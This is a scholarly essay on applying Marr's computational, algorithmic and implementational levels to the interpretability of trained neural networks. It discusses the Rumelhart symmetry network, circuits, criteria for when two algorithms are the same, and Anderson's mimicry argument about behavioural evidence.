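# Marr's algorithmic level as the target of neural network interpretability

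## Marr's three levels and what a trained network is

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, divided the explanation of any information-processing system into three levels. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that produce the output from the input. The implementational level covers how those representations and steps are physically realised. Marr had brains and ordinary computers in mind, but researchers now also apply his scheme to artificial neural networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, sorts attempts to explain such models roughly by Marr's levels. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it usually aims to find an explanation at the algorithmic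 level, that is, an algorithm inside a network that nobody programmed step by step. Whether there is such an algorithm to find depends on what Marr meant by the levels and on what training does to a network.

### The cash register

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the "what" is addition, and the "why" comes from four rules of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer owing nothing. Marr wrote that these rules define addition, but addition on a clock face, where 10 and 5 make 3, also obeys them, so a shopkeeper would need a further rule to stop totals from wrapping round. This barely affects his point that one can work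 out the right function from the task before thinking about the machinery.

The register also needs a notation for numbers and a procedure for combining them, and the function it computes doesn't determine either. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others; for example, a power of ten is obvious in Arabic numerals and a power of two is obvious in binary. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that the choice of notation belongs to the algorithmic level, although the fact that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers belongs to the computational level.

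Even with the notation fixed, there are several procedures for adding two numbers. The school method adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. For 37 + 48, 7 and 8 make 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3, 4 and 1 make 8. Another method adds the tens (70), then the units (15), then the two results. A third counts up 48 steps from 37. All three give 85, but the first produces a carried 1 along the way, the second a partial sum of 70, and the third a running count. A claim about an algorithm is a claim about such intermediate quantities, and one cannot infer them from the answer alone.

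Marr noted that cash registers, whether mechanical or electronic, usually carry digits when they add. The same algorithm can therefore run on toothed wheels or transistors, or be followed by a child with a pencil. Marr also gave the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multiple realizability, meaning that different algorithms can compute the same function and different physical systems can implement the same algorithm.

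The levels constrain one another a little. Marr called them "coupled, but only loosely". His earlier working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. One would use the Fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers, and a parallel optical algorithm with a laser and photographic plates. The hardware affects which algorithm is more convenient, but the function stays the same.

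The exact number of levels matters little. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four "nearly independent" levels. The extra one lay between the algorithm and the basic components, and contained mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, wrote that the passage in *Vision* rests directly on the 1976 paper, and that any attempt at a complete list of levels is arbitrary.

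All three of Marr's questions can be asked about a whole system and about any part of it that processes information, even though the whole is at a higher level of organisation than its parts. A more serious misreading treats Marr's levels as sizes, with single neurons at the bottom and the whole brain at the top. Bechtel and Shagrir call them "levels of analysis" to prevent this misreading.

### What training fixes

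An artificial neural network is a long arithmetical formula that engineers draw as a diagram of connected units. Each unit takes on a number, its activation, which depends on the input. The units stand in layers. The first layer holds the input (the brightness of pixels, say, or a code for a word), the last holds the output, and those in between are hidden layers. Every connection has a weight, a number that says how strongly one unit affects another. In the simplest networks unit *j* receives the total

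x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i + b_j

where y_i is the activation of unit *i* in an earlier layer, w_ji is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*, and b_j is a constant, the bias. A fixed non-linear function then turns this total into the unit's own activation. Modern language models have further operations, but those too are arithmetic on weights and activations.

In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wrote every connection of their small networks by hand to make them compute logical functions. As *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) notes, the weights of such a network were open to interpretation, and anyone could understand how it worked. Training does away with the handwork. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the core of the method that engineers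 still use. The weights start at small random values. A computer runs the network on examples for which the right answer is known and calculates a loss, a single number for how far the outputs fall short. In the 1986 paper this was

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)²

where *c* runs over the examples, *j* over the output units, and *d* is the desired output. Back-propagation works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

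Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

and the cycle repeats, often a great many times. This is gradient descent.

No one writes down how to get from the input to the output during this procedure. The programmer chooses the architecture (how many units, in which layers, with which connections), the examples, the loss, and a few settings such as the step size ε. The only activations in the loss formula are those of the output units. Rumelhart and colleagues described hidden units as units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

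Their first example is a network small enough to inspect in full. It has six input units, each taking the value 0 or 1, two hidden units, and an output unit that should come on only if the input pattern is its own mirror image. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the network could do the task, and the three researchers could work out its method from the weights. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirrored inputs are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern gives the unit a total input of zero. Within each half of the input, the weights have sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which the network learned without being told to use powers of two. Each of the eight possible patterns on one side therefore contributes a different amount, and only its mirror image on the other side can cancel it exactly. A total of zero leaves both hidden units off, because their biases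 are negative, and leaves the output unit on, because its bias is positive. The two hidden units have the same weights with opposite signs, so any other pattern switches one of them on, and that unit suppresses the output.

Rumelhart and colleagues explained less of how their second network worked. It was given a person and a relationship, such as "has-aunt", and had to name the relative. The people came from two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts about the trees, and it got the other four right. They shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent after every change to make the weights easier to read. Among the six hidden units that received the person's name, one separated the English from the Italians, another coded the person's generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. The input had one unit per person,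 so none of these features was explicit in it. This finding concerns representation, which is only half of the algorithmic level. The paper has no step-by-step account of how the later layers get from a generation and a branch to a name.

Gradient descent is also an algorithm, and it is fully known because people wrote it. It is easy to confuse with the procedure that the network carries out after training, when its weights no longer change. Poggio proposed learning as a further level above Marr's computational one, and observed that someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce that ability without understanding the algorithm the machine uses. In a comment that Poggio printed with his paper, Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr, suggested a tidier arrangement in which learning has its own computational theory, algorithm and mechanism, alongside those of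 the learned ability. In this arrangement, the programmer supplies the algorithm for learning, and interpretability researchers are trying to find the algorithm that the network has learned.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Interpretability researchers know every weight in a network, can record every activation, and can change any of these while the network runs. No neuroscientist has such access to a brain. Yet, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes, one can understand each part of a network and still not understand the system.

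Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the goal of interpreting a network as finding "a succinct algorithmic process" that explains the model's decisions on a given task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions behind this work. The first is that activations encode the state of internal variables, which researchers often call features. The second is that successive layers combine these features in circuits, where a circuit is a subset of the units and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. The third is that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe and, at some level, understand. This third assumption is a claim about Marr's algorithmic level, and many researchers hold it informally as a premise. The evidence for it comes mostly from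 small cases. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers had so far dissected only toy models and small fragments of larger networks. Sun and Toneva add that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

Marr might have had doubts about studying a network's parts before knowing what it computes. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, and he urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms from neurophysiology before one knows what information a system needs to represent. Complete access to a network's parts removes only some of this concern. Rumelhart and colleagues could interpret the symmetry network partly because they knew exactly what function it computed before they examined its weights.

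### Underdetermination, indeterminacy and grain

Two researchers might study the same network and attribute different algorithms to it. The kind of difference between those algorithms matters, as the symmetry network illustrates.

Suppose two researchers have seen only the network's answers. One proposes that it checks the outermost pair of inputs, then the next pair, then the innermost, records a yes or no for each, and gives a final yes if all three match. The other proposes the cancelling totals described above. Both proposals fit all 64 answers. This is called underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits several incompatible algorithms, whether or not one of them is correct. More evidence may resolve it. Here, the weights rule out the first proposal because they leave no units that could hold a separate yes or no for each pair. Marr reported a similar case involving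 the brain. He and Poggio published two algorithms for stereo vision, in 1976 and 1979, for the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first but uses something close to the second.

Now give both researchers every weight. Call the inputs on one side *a*, *b*, *c*, their mirror images *a′*, *b′*, *c′*, and the three weights *u*, *v*, *w*. Leaving the bias aside, the total that reaches a hidden unit is

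u(a − a′) + v(b − b′) + w(c − c′) = (ua + vb + wc) − (ua′ + vb′ + wc′)

One researcher reads the left-hand side as the algorithm, which takes the difference within each mirrored pair and then adds up the weighted differences. The other prefers the right-hand side, which gives each half of the input a code number and then subtracts one code from the other. The intermediate quantities are different, and no unit in the network holds either set, because all six terms go into a single sum. A chip has to add the terms in some order, but the order can vary from one machine to the next. If the network must be running one of these two algorithms, it is hard to see what could make it one rather than the other. This would be indeterminacy, meaning that no fact makes one algorithm, and not its rivals, the one the system runs. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine defended a similar thesis about language. *The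 Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that there are always alternative translations, and "nothing objective in the world can decide which translation is the right one". One can resist the conclusion for the symmetry network by saying that it runs neither algorithm, only the weighted sum that both of them rearrange. That seems a fair reply for two hidden units. It is less obvious that a large network always has such a neutral description, or that a person could still follow it.

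Two accounts of a network are rivals only if they cannot both be true. If one researcher says that the network tests whether a weighted sum comes to zero, and another lists the weights as 14.2, 7.2, 3.6 and so on, they do not disagree. Their descriptions differ in grain, meaning how much detail they keep. Marr's example was a bottle of gas, which can be described by its temperature and pressure or, at a finer grain, by an equation for every particle. The physicist's job is to show that the two descriptions are consistent.

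Evidence may fail to settle which algorithm a system runs (underdetermination), or there may be no fact about which one it runs (indeterminacy). For a brain, this distinction can make little practical difference for a long time, because there is always more to measure. A trained network, however, can be measured completely. If two incompatible algorithms fit all of its weights and activations, then either something else decides between them, perhaps the task or the course of training, or nothing does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several algorithms whose causal structure matched the same network, though it takes further argument to show that they are rivals and not descriptions at different levels of detail. It remains an open question whether a trained network has a determinate algorithm and, if it does, whether its weights and activations settle which one it is.

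## How interpretability researchers assign the levels to a network

To ask whether a trained network has a determinate algorithm, one must first decide which facts about the network are algorithmic and which are implementational. Researchers who apply Marr's scheme to neural networks disagree about whether circuits belong at the algorithmic or the implementational level. They also disagree about which of these levels the network's arithmetic belongs to. Some of these differences are only about terminology, but others affect what would count as finding a network's algorithm.

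### The training method or the trained network

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) proposed Marr's levels as a common vocabulary for debates about machine learning. Their first case is the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its task is to choose actions that maximise reward. They identify the algorithmic level with Q-learning, a training method in which the system estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After a move, it corrects the estimate using the reward it received and its own estimate for the next situation. They place the neural network that produces these estimates at the implementational level, along with the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) and various settings.

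They then analyse one part of the same system, the convolutional network that processes the screen image by applying the same small set of weights at every position. In this analysis, the convolutional network is the algorithm and the processor that runs it is the implementation. The network is one level higher than in the first analysis, but the two are consistent because the first covers the whole system and the second covers a part. In both analyses, the algorithmic level leaves out everything the network learned, so a convolutional network with random weights would get the same algorithmic description.

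Hamrick and Mohamed discuss the complaint that a system playing the game Breakout does not really know what a paddle is. They read it as a criticism either of the system's goal, which is reward rather than the discovery of objects, or of the type of network, whose representations may be poorly suited to objects. An interpretability researcher would instead ask whether any pattern of activations in the trained network tracks the paddle's position, and whether later steps in the computation use that pattern.

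Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply Marr's levels to the trained network and call analyses of the learning process "orthogonal". They point out that the result is trivial without some interpretation, because the representations are then just lists of activations and the algorithm is just the forward pass, the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. They therefore divide the algorithmic level into semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties the activations represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations the network performs on those representations.

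One of Davies and Khakzar's examples is the induction circuit, which researchers have found in language models. If a text contains the name "Dursley" and later reads "Durs", the circuit can lead the model to continue with "ley", because that is what followed "Durs" the first time. Finding an earlier match and copying what came after it is an algorithm in Davies and Khakzar's sense, and no programmer wrote it into the model. They disagree with Hamrick and Mohamed only about what the word "algorithm" refers to, since a system can have both a learning algorithm and a learned one.

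### The straightforward explanation

The forward pass itself is harder to assign to a level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the full trace of a network's computation on one input a "straightforward explanation" and puts it at the implementational level. The trace records every step by which the network *f* turns the input *x* into the output *y*, so it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y.

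The symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues provides a small example of a trace. In this example, two mirrored inputs are on, with weights of 14.2 and −14.2 to the first hidden unit, and the other four inputs are off. The first hidden unit receives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, and the second receives −14.2 + 14.2 = 0. With the biases added, both hidden units stay off and the output unit comes on. The trace fully explains why the network accepted this pattern, but it does not use the idea of symmetry, and each of the other 63 patterns needs its own trace.

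Every network has a trace for every input, so an explanation that gives the trace is always available. *A Mathematical Philosophy* objects that such an explanation is usually neither concise nor illuminating, and that it leaves out the features the network learned.

Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels to assign to matrix multiplications, which make up most of a network's arithmetic. *A Mathematical Philosophy* counts both the multiplications and the hardware that performs them as implementation. *Understanding Large Language Models* treats the hardware as the substrate and calls the multiplications a "computer algorithm". Marr's cash register example gives some support to the second usage, since engineers can run the same multiplications on different hardware, just as different machines can use the same method of addition. The first usage follows the comparison with the brain,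 in which units and weights correspond to neurons and their connections.

Whether to call the forward pass a network's algorithm is a matter of terminology. But if the forward pass counts, every network has an algorithm and interpretability researchers have none left to discover. The claim that a network runs an algorithm can be wrong only if "algorithm" means something more abstract than the arithmetic.

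*A Mathematical Philosophy* calls an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's own over some range of inputs. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs, and it excludes explanations that reach the right answers by the wrong steps. However, the full trace of the network's computation matches every activation exactly, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a more abstract algorithm from the trace. The algorithm must have some further merit, such as brevity or the use of learned features.

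### Where circuits belong

Other researchers have sorted interpretability methods by level. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommended using Marr's scheme to organise methods from neuroscience and interpretability. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar proposal at about the same time, but added a level of "primitives", the basic operations that make up a model's algorithms. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used the scheme to match research on language models with methods from cognitive science.

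A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations in one run with those from another to see what changes. In representation engineering, they find and edit patterns of activation that represent a concept. In the transformer, the design behind most language models, attention heads move information between positions in a text, and MLPs process each position separately.

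| Source | Object of analysis | What counts as algorithm | What counts as implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed, first case | A system that learns to play games | Q-learning | The network's architecture, the optimiser and settings |
| Hamrick and Mohamed, second case | The image-processing part of that system | The convolutional network | The processors that run it |
| Davies and Khakzar | A trained network | Learned representations and the operations on them, which they describe as circuits | The physical or software medium |
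| *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* | A trained network | Steps over learned features that match the network's layers | Matrix multiplications with the weights, and the hardware |
| He and colleagues | A trained network | Representations and steps; sparse autoencoders and representation engineering help to find them | Circuits, units, layers and attention heads |
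| Vilas and colleagues | A trained network | A sequence of steps that people can understand | Components, such as MLPs, that carry out the primitives; automated searches for circuits |
| Ku and colleagues | A large language model | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour | Units, weights and circuits; activation patching and sparse autoencoders |
| *Understanding Large Language Models* | A large language model | What circuit analysis finds | What the analysis of single neurons finds |

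The disagreement over circuits comes mostly from two uses of the word. Researchers use "circuit" both for a set of units and connections, which is part of the implementation, and for the procedure those parts carry out. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Circuit analysis indicates that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. He et al. could accept that these two steps are an algorithm and still classify the units that carry them out as implementation.

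Vilas and colleagues warn that researchers often locate a component that has a causal effect on some behaviour without establishing what the component does. They cite research on how language models recall facts, which traced factual information to MLPs in the middle layers. Later work found that intervening there did not reliably edit the facts as expected. They tentatively suggest that a step-by-step account of recall might have led to a better prediction.

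Interpretability researchers have sketched an algorithmic-level account of how a language model recalls facts. Given "The capital of France is", the model raises the scores of words associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together. It then combines the scores and outputs the word with the highest total, which should be "Paris". The algorithm's primitive is a key-value memory, in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and a paired vector raises the scores of associated words. MLPs or attention layers can implement this memory.

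Vilas and colleagues took this algorithm from work by Chughtai and colleagues. Ku and colleagues discuss the same work in their section on the implementational level, even though they describe the finding as a "distributed, multi-part" algorithm. They seem to have sorted the research by method. Their algorithmic level borrows from cognitive psychology, which infers mental processes from behaviour, and their implementational level borrows from neuroscience. At the algorithmic level, for instance, they report that models which handle both text and images find a distinctive object easily, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, the models do worse as distractors increase. They take this as a sign that the models process several objects in parallel and confuse their shared features.

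Many companies do not release the weights of their leading models, which gives researchers a practical reason to rely on behaviour. But the kind of evidence does not determine the level of a claim. "The model processes objects in parallel" is an algorithmic claim whether it rests on error rates or on activation patching. Ku and colleagues' disagreement with the others about circuits is therefore also largely about words, although there is still a question of how much behaviour could establish on its own.

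Ku and colleagues also say that neural networks "blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels". This could mean that some facts belong in both descriptions. In the symmetry network, for example, the weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 are facts about its connections, but they are also the code that distinguishes one half-pattern from another, so changing one changes the other. An ordinary computer, by contrast, keeps its program separate from its processor. If blurring means only this kind of overlap, it is no great obstacle to describing the algorithm. The problem would be more serious if, for some network, no accurate description of the steps were much shorter than the list of weights, because there would then be nothing to put at the algorithmic level except the arithmetic.

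### Reasons to look beyond the arithmetic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues for seeking a higher-level explanation mainly because understanding involves compression. Someone who knows the equation of an idealised pendulum and its starting position can reproduce all its later positions without storing them. Compression is not sufficient, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original, but an explanation that people can use should be short. The paper suggests that the explanation's length should grow more slowly than the network's number of parameters (weights and biases) and should not depend on the number of inputs.

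A language model's weights already compress its behaviour, because a finite list of numbers determines its response to more inputs than anyone could write down. But the list has one entry for every parameter, so it does not compress the network itself. Interpretability researchers therefore aim for a description that is also shorter than the list of weights.

*A Mathematical Philosophy* points out that an account based only on inputs and outputs must either leave out many cases or lump them together, and so may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who has the weights can predict the network's output on a new input perfectly by running it, but an algorithm is still useful because it can cover a whole class of inputs at once. For the symmetry network, we can use the algorithm to predict that all 56 asymmetrical patterns will fail, without having to run any of them.

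That conclusion depends on how closely the algorithm matches the weights. The weights 14.2, 7.2 and 3.6 are not exactly in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The discrepancy is harmless here because the smallest total that an asymmetrical pattern can produce, leaving the bias aside, is 14.2 − 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.4, well away from zero. In a larger network, small discrepancies might add up, and researchers would have to check the weights to find out.

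The best reason to describe a network by its algorithm rather than its arithmetic is that an algorithm may transfer between models, which the weights cannot do. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end with different ones, so tracing one reveals little about the other. Vilas and colleagues note that researchers typically want mechanisms that survive changes in the starting weights and training settings, and that still hold in larger models. They give key-value memories as a promising case, since researchers have found them in transformers trained on different tasks and kinds of data. But they acknowledge that starting weights and settings often affect a model's inner workings. Of the reasons to prefer an algorithm, transfer therefore depends most on universality, which is an unproven hypothesis.

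### Objections to the target

One objection is that there is no single algorithmic level to aim at. *A Mathematical Philosophy* quotes Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who wants to steer a model may be content with a rough account, while someone who wants to guarantee its safety may need a much finer one. The paper adds that people must also choose how to measure precision. The objection seems right, but it does not show that networks lack algorithms. There may be several true accounts of a network at different levels of detail, which undermines the idea that research on it would be finished once someone had found "the" algorithm.

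People also might not be able to understand the algorithm. Vilas and colleagues define an algorithmic description as a sequence of human-understandable steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy* instead supposes that a network which generalises already contains an explanation, in its computations over learned representations, and treats whether people can grasp that explanation as a separate question. It uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's behaviour but that no one could translate into human terms. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that most or all of the important behaviour is understandable. The paper does not argue for this conjecture, but says that interpretability research depends on at least the weaker version.

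The choice of definition affects what researchers could conclude from a failed search. If they searched a network thoroughly and found no readable sequence of steps, Vilas and colleagues' definition would give them reason to say that the network had no algorithmic description. Under the other definition, the network might still have an algorithm that they could not understand.

Another criticism accepts the algorithmic level as the target but objects to studying it in isolation. Bechtel and Shagrir hold that each level constrains the others, and Vilas and colleagues cite David Danks and Bradley Love for a similar view. Results at one level can suggest what to look for at another, or rule out possibilities there. In neuroscience, a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain how the worm behaves, as He and colleagues note. Vilas and colleagues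 add that researchers had long known which brain regions process speech, but understood the roles of those regions much better after proposing the steps of the computation.

In a trained network, the implementation constrains the algorithm unusually tightly, more than Marr's remark that the levels are only loosely coupled would suggest. Researchers have access to the weights, and any algorithm they propose must be one that the network carries out with those weights. They can rule out some proposals without examining the weights, because the network's architecture cannot compute the function in question.

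The computational level also constrains hypotheses about the algorithm, but this constraint is easy to neglect because the training objective looks too simple to be informative. Ku and colleagues report an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. If GPT-4 counted the letters one by one, there would be no reason to expect this gap. The training objective gives a reason to expect it, because the model learned to predict likely text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29.

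## What counts as an algorithm, and why behaviour does not reveal it

GPT-4's uneven letter counts are evidence against one simple algorithm, but they do not show which algorithm GPT-4 uses. How much such behavioural evidence can establish depends partly on what makes two algorithms different, and computer scientists do not agree on that.

### Between a function and a program

Insertion sort and mergesort are two standard ways of putting a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and slips each into its place among those already sorted. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Given the list 5, 2, 4, 1, they go through these states:

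| Insertion sort | Mergesort |
|---|---|
| 5 2 4 1 | 5 2 4 1 |
| 2 5 4 1 | 2 5 4 1 |
| 2 4 5 1 | 2 5 1 4 |
| 1 2 4 5 | 1 2 4 5 |

Both procedures give the same output for every list, so they compute the same function. They differ in the third state and in the number of comparisons they make. Insertion sort makes six here and mergesort five, and the gap grows quickly as lists get longer. With 1,024 items in reverse order, insertion sort makes 523,776 comparisons and mergesort at most 10,240.

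An algorithm is therefore more than a function, but it is less than a program. The logician Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, makes the point with mergesort, which he writes as an equation:

sort(u) = u if u has at most one item; otherwise merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u))

A compiler, the software that turns such a definition into instructions for a processor, can produce many different machines from it. One sorts the left half first, another sorts the right half first, and a third sorts both at once. The usual proof that mergesort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons does not depend on these differences. Moschovakis concludes that mergesort is a single object, fixed by the equations, and that the various machines implement it.

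### Attempts to say when two algorithms are the same

Moschovakis defines an algorithm as a "recursor", roughly a system of recursive equations considered apart from its notation. Two recursors count as the same algorithm if reordering the equations and relabelling the values turns one into the other. An algorithm in this sense is always relative to a set of given operations, which for mergesort include comparing two items and removing the first item of a list.

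This criterion is precise but strict. It counts a procedure that computes a quantity twice as a different algorithm from one that computes it once and reuses the result. Moschovakis defends this distinction, calling the second an optimisation of the first, but he grants that his relation is "very fine" and that practical uses need coarser ones. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the records of a program's steps, so that two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. No precise definition has won general acceptance, as Moschovakis acknowledges in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*.

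The logician Richard Shore asked for an equivalence relation on programs that captures "the same algorithm". An equivalence relation sorts things into groups without overlap, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, A must be equivalent to C. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such relation could do everything people want of it.

Competent people disagree about when two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual textbook version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Starting from 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, going from (48, 18) through (30, 18), (12, 18) and (12, 6) to (6, 6). A third version replaces the larger number with its distance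 from the nearest multiple of the smaller. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, which is a multiple of 18, this version reaches 6 in one step without producing 12. Mathematicians call all three the Euclidean algorithm, even though the third sometimes shares no intermediate state with the first.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on a person's purpose. Suppose someone wants to compute f(g(x)) using one program for g and another for f. They can compute g(x), store it and pass it to f, which is fast but may take a lot of memory, or they can recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. An engineer with strict limits on memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might consider the difference a detail.

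Even for one person with one purpose, "the same algorithm" does not seem to be an equivalence relation. Andreas Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into stacks of three to five, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks in pairs. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to change the algorithm. But with stacks of one paper the procedure is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort, so a series of small changes turns one into the other. If sameness were an equivalence relation and each small change preserved it, mergesort and insertion sort would be the same algorithm, yet textbooks treat them as different.

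The argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and it has the same limits. The lack of a sharp boundary between insertion sort and mergesort does not make them the same, and a researcher can still ask whether a network does something much closer to one than to the other. Blass and colleagues rule out only a single relation that would settle every case for every purpose.

Another of their examples poses a harder problem for interpretability. On a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, one can write the number 5 as five strokes. The natural way to divide numbers written like this is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm can become exactly the same program, which would then express two algorithms. Blass and colleagues avoid this by using a language in which the programmer can write each algorithm at its "natural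 level of abstraction", with division as a single step if that is what the programmer means. Interpretability researchers cannot do this, because a network's weights are a low-level program and nobody wrote a higher-level one. The two readings of the symmetry network's weighted sum raise the same problem.

The phrase "the algorithm of a network" is therefore incomplete until one specifies which operations count as single steps and which differences between procedures matter for the purpose at hand. For example, if the purpose is to predict the effect of changing the network's activations, two procedures with different intermediate quantities would usually count as different, even if they gave the same answers in the same time.

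### Strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists needed a similar standard for comparing computer models with minds. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, in which two systems compute the same function, from strong equivalence, in which they compute it using the same algorithm. A program that plays chess as well as a person may be only weakly equivalent to that person. Pylyshyn held that a model of thinking should be strongly equivalent to the thinker.

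Strong equivalence requires a fixed set of primitive operations, which a system performs without carrying out another algorithm. Pylyshyn called these operations, along with the system's memory and its limits, the functional architecture. If taking a remainder is a primitive, a system can follow the division version of Euclid's algorithm directly. If subtraction is the only arithmetical primitive, the system has to build division out of subtractions, and the division version may no longer differ from the subtraction version.

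Pylyshyn proposed ways to find the primitive operations of the mind. One was timing, since a problem that requires more primitive steps in the model should generally take people longer. Another was cognitive impenetrability. An operation belongs to the architecture only if a person's beliefs and goals cannot change how it works. If telling people how a physical process behaves changes how they imagine it, their knowledge is shaping the result, so the result does not reveal a fixed mechanism.

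Engineers chose a network's primitive operations, but an algorithm stated in those operations is just the forward pass. Anyone who says that a network compares two numbers or copies a word is treating a larger block of arithmetic as a single step, and has to give a reason for grouping the arithmetic that way.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Pylyshyn and John Anderson had argued for propositions. Anderson (1978) then argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour could not settle which view was right.

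His argument treats a psychological model as three operations. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. For a simple task, the response is D(T(E(S))).

Now take a different format of representation and a translation *f* that gives each old representation its own counterpart in the new format. The translation must be reversible by some computable procedure, f⁻¹. One can then define a second model that encodes each stimulus as f(E(S)) and has these operations:

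T* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, translate forward with f

D* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply D

Each translation back undoes the translation forward before it, so the second model always gives the same response as the first. It also goes through a matching sequence of internal states. If both models take the same time for each step, they also predict the same reaction times.

Anderson uses an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. An imagery model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns the grid a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored copy. A propositional model lists the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles to an axis. If it changes the recorded orientation in the same small steps as the imagery model, it needs just as many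 of them. Longer response times for more steeply tilted letters therefore cannot favour one model over the other.

The argument holds only if the new format preserves every distinction that the old one makes, so behaviour can still rule out a format that loses information people demonstrably have. The mimic may also have to translate, transform and translate back in the time the original takes to transform once. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, and that a mimic might be needlessly complicated, although he thought simpler versions usually existed. He concluded that evidence can support a representation paired with a process, but not a representation by itself. He wrote that psychologists could not establish whether the format was pictorial or propositional without "decisive physiological data".

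Pylyshyn replied in 1979, arguing in outline that one model can easily mimic another if it may have whatever primitive operations and speeds it needs. Someone who adjusts the speed of each operation to fit the data has described the data without explaining them. A serious model has to use one architecture for many tasks, which excludes most mimics. The reply is right about what makes a good explanation, but psychologists who have only behavioural data must infer the architecture from behaviour too, so the constraint is only as reliable as that inference.

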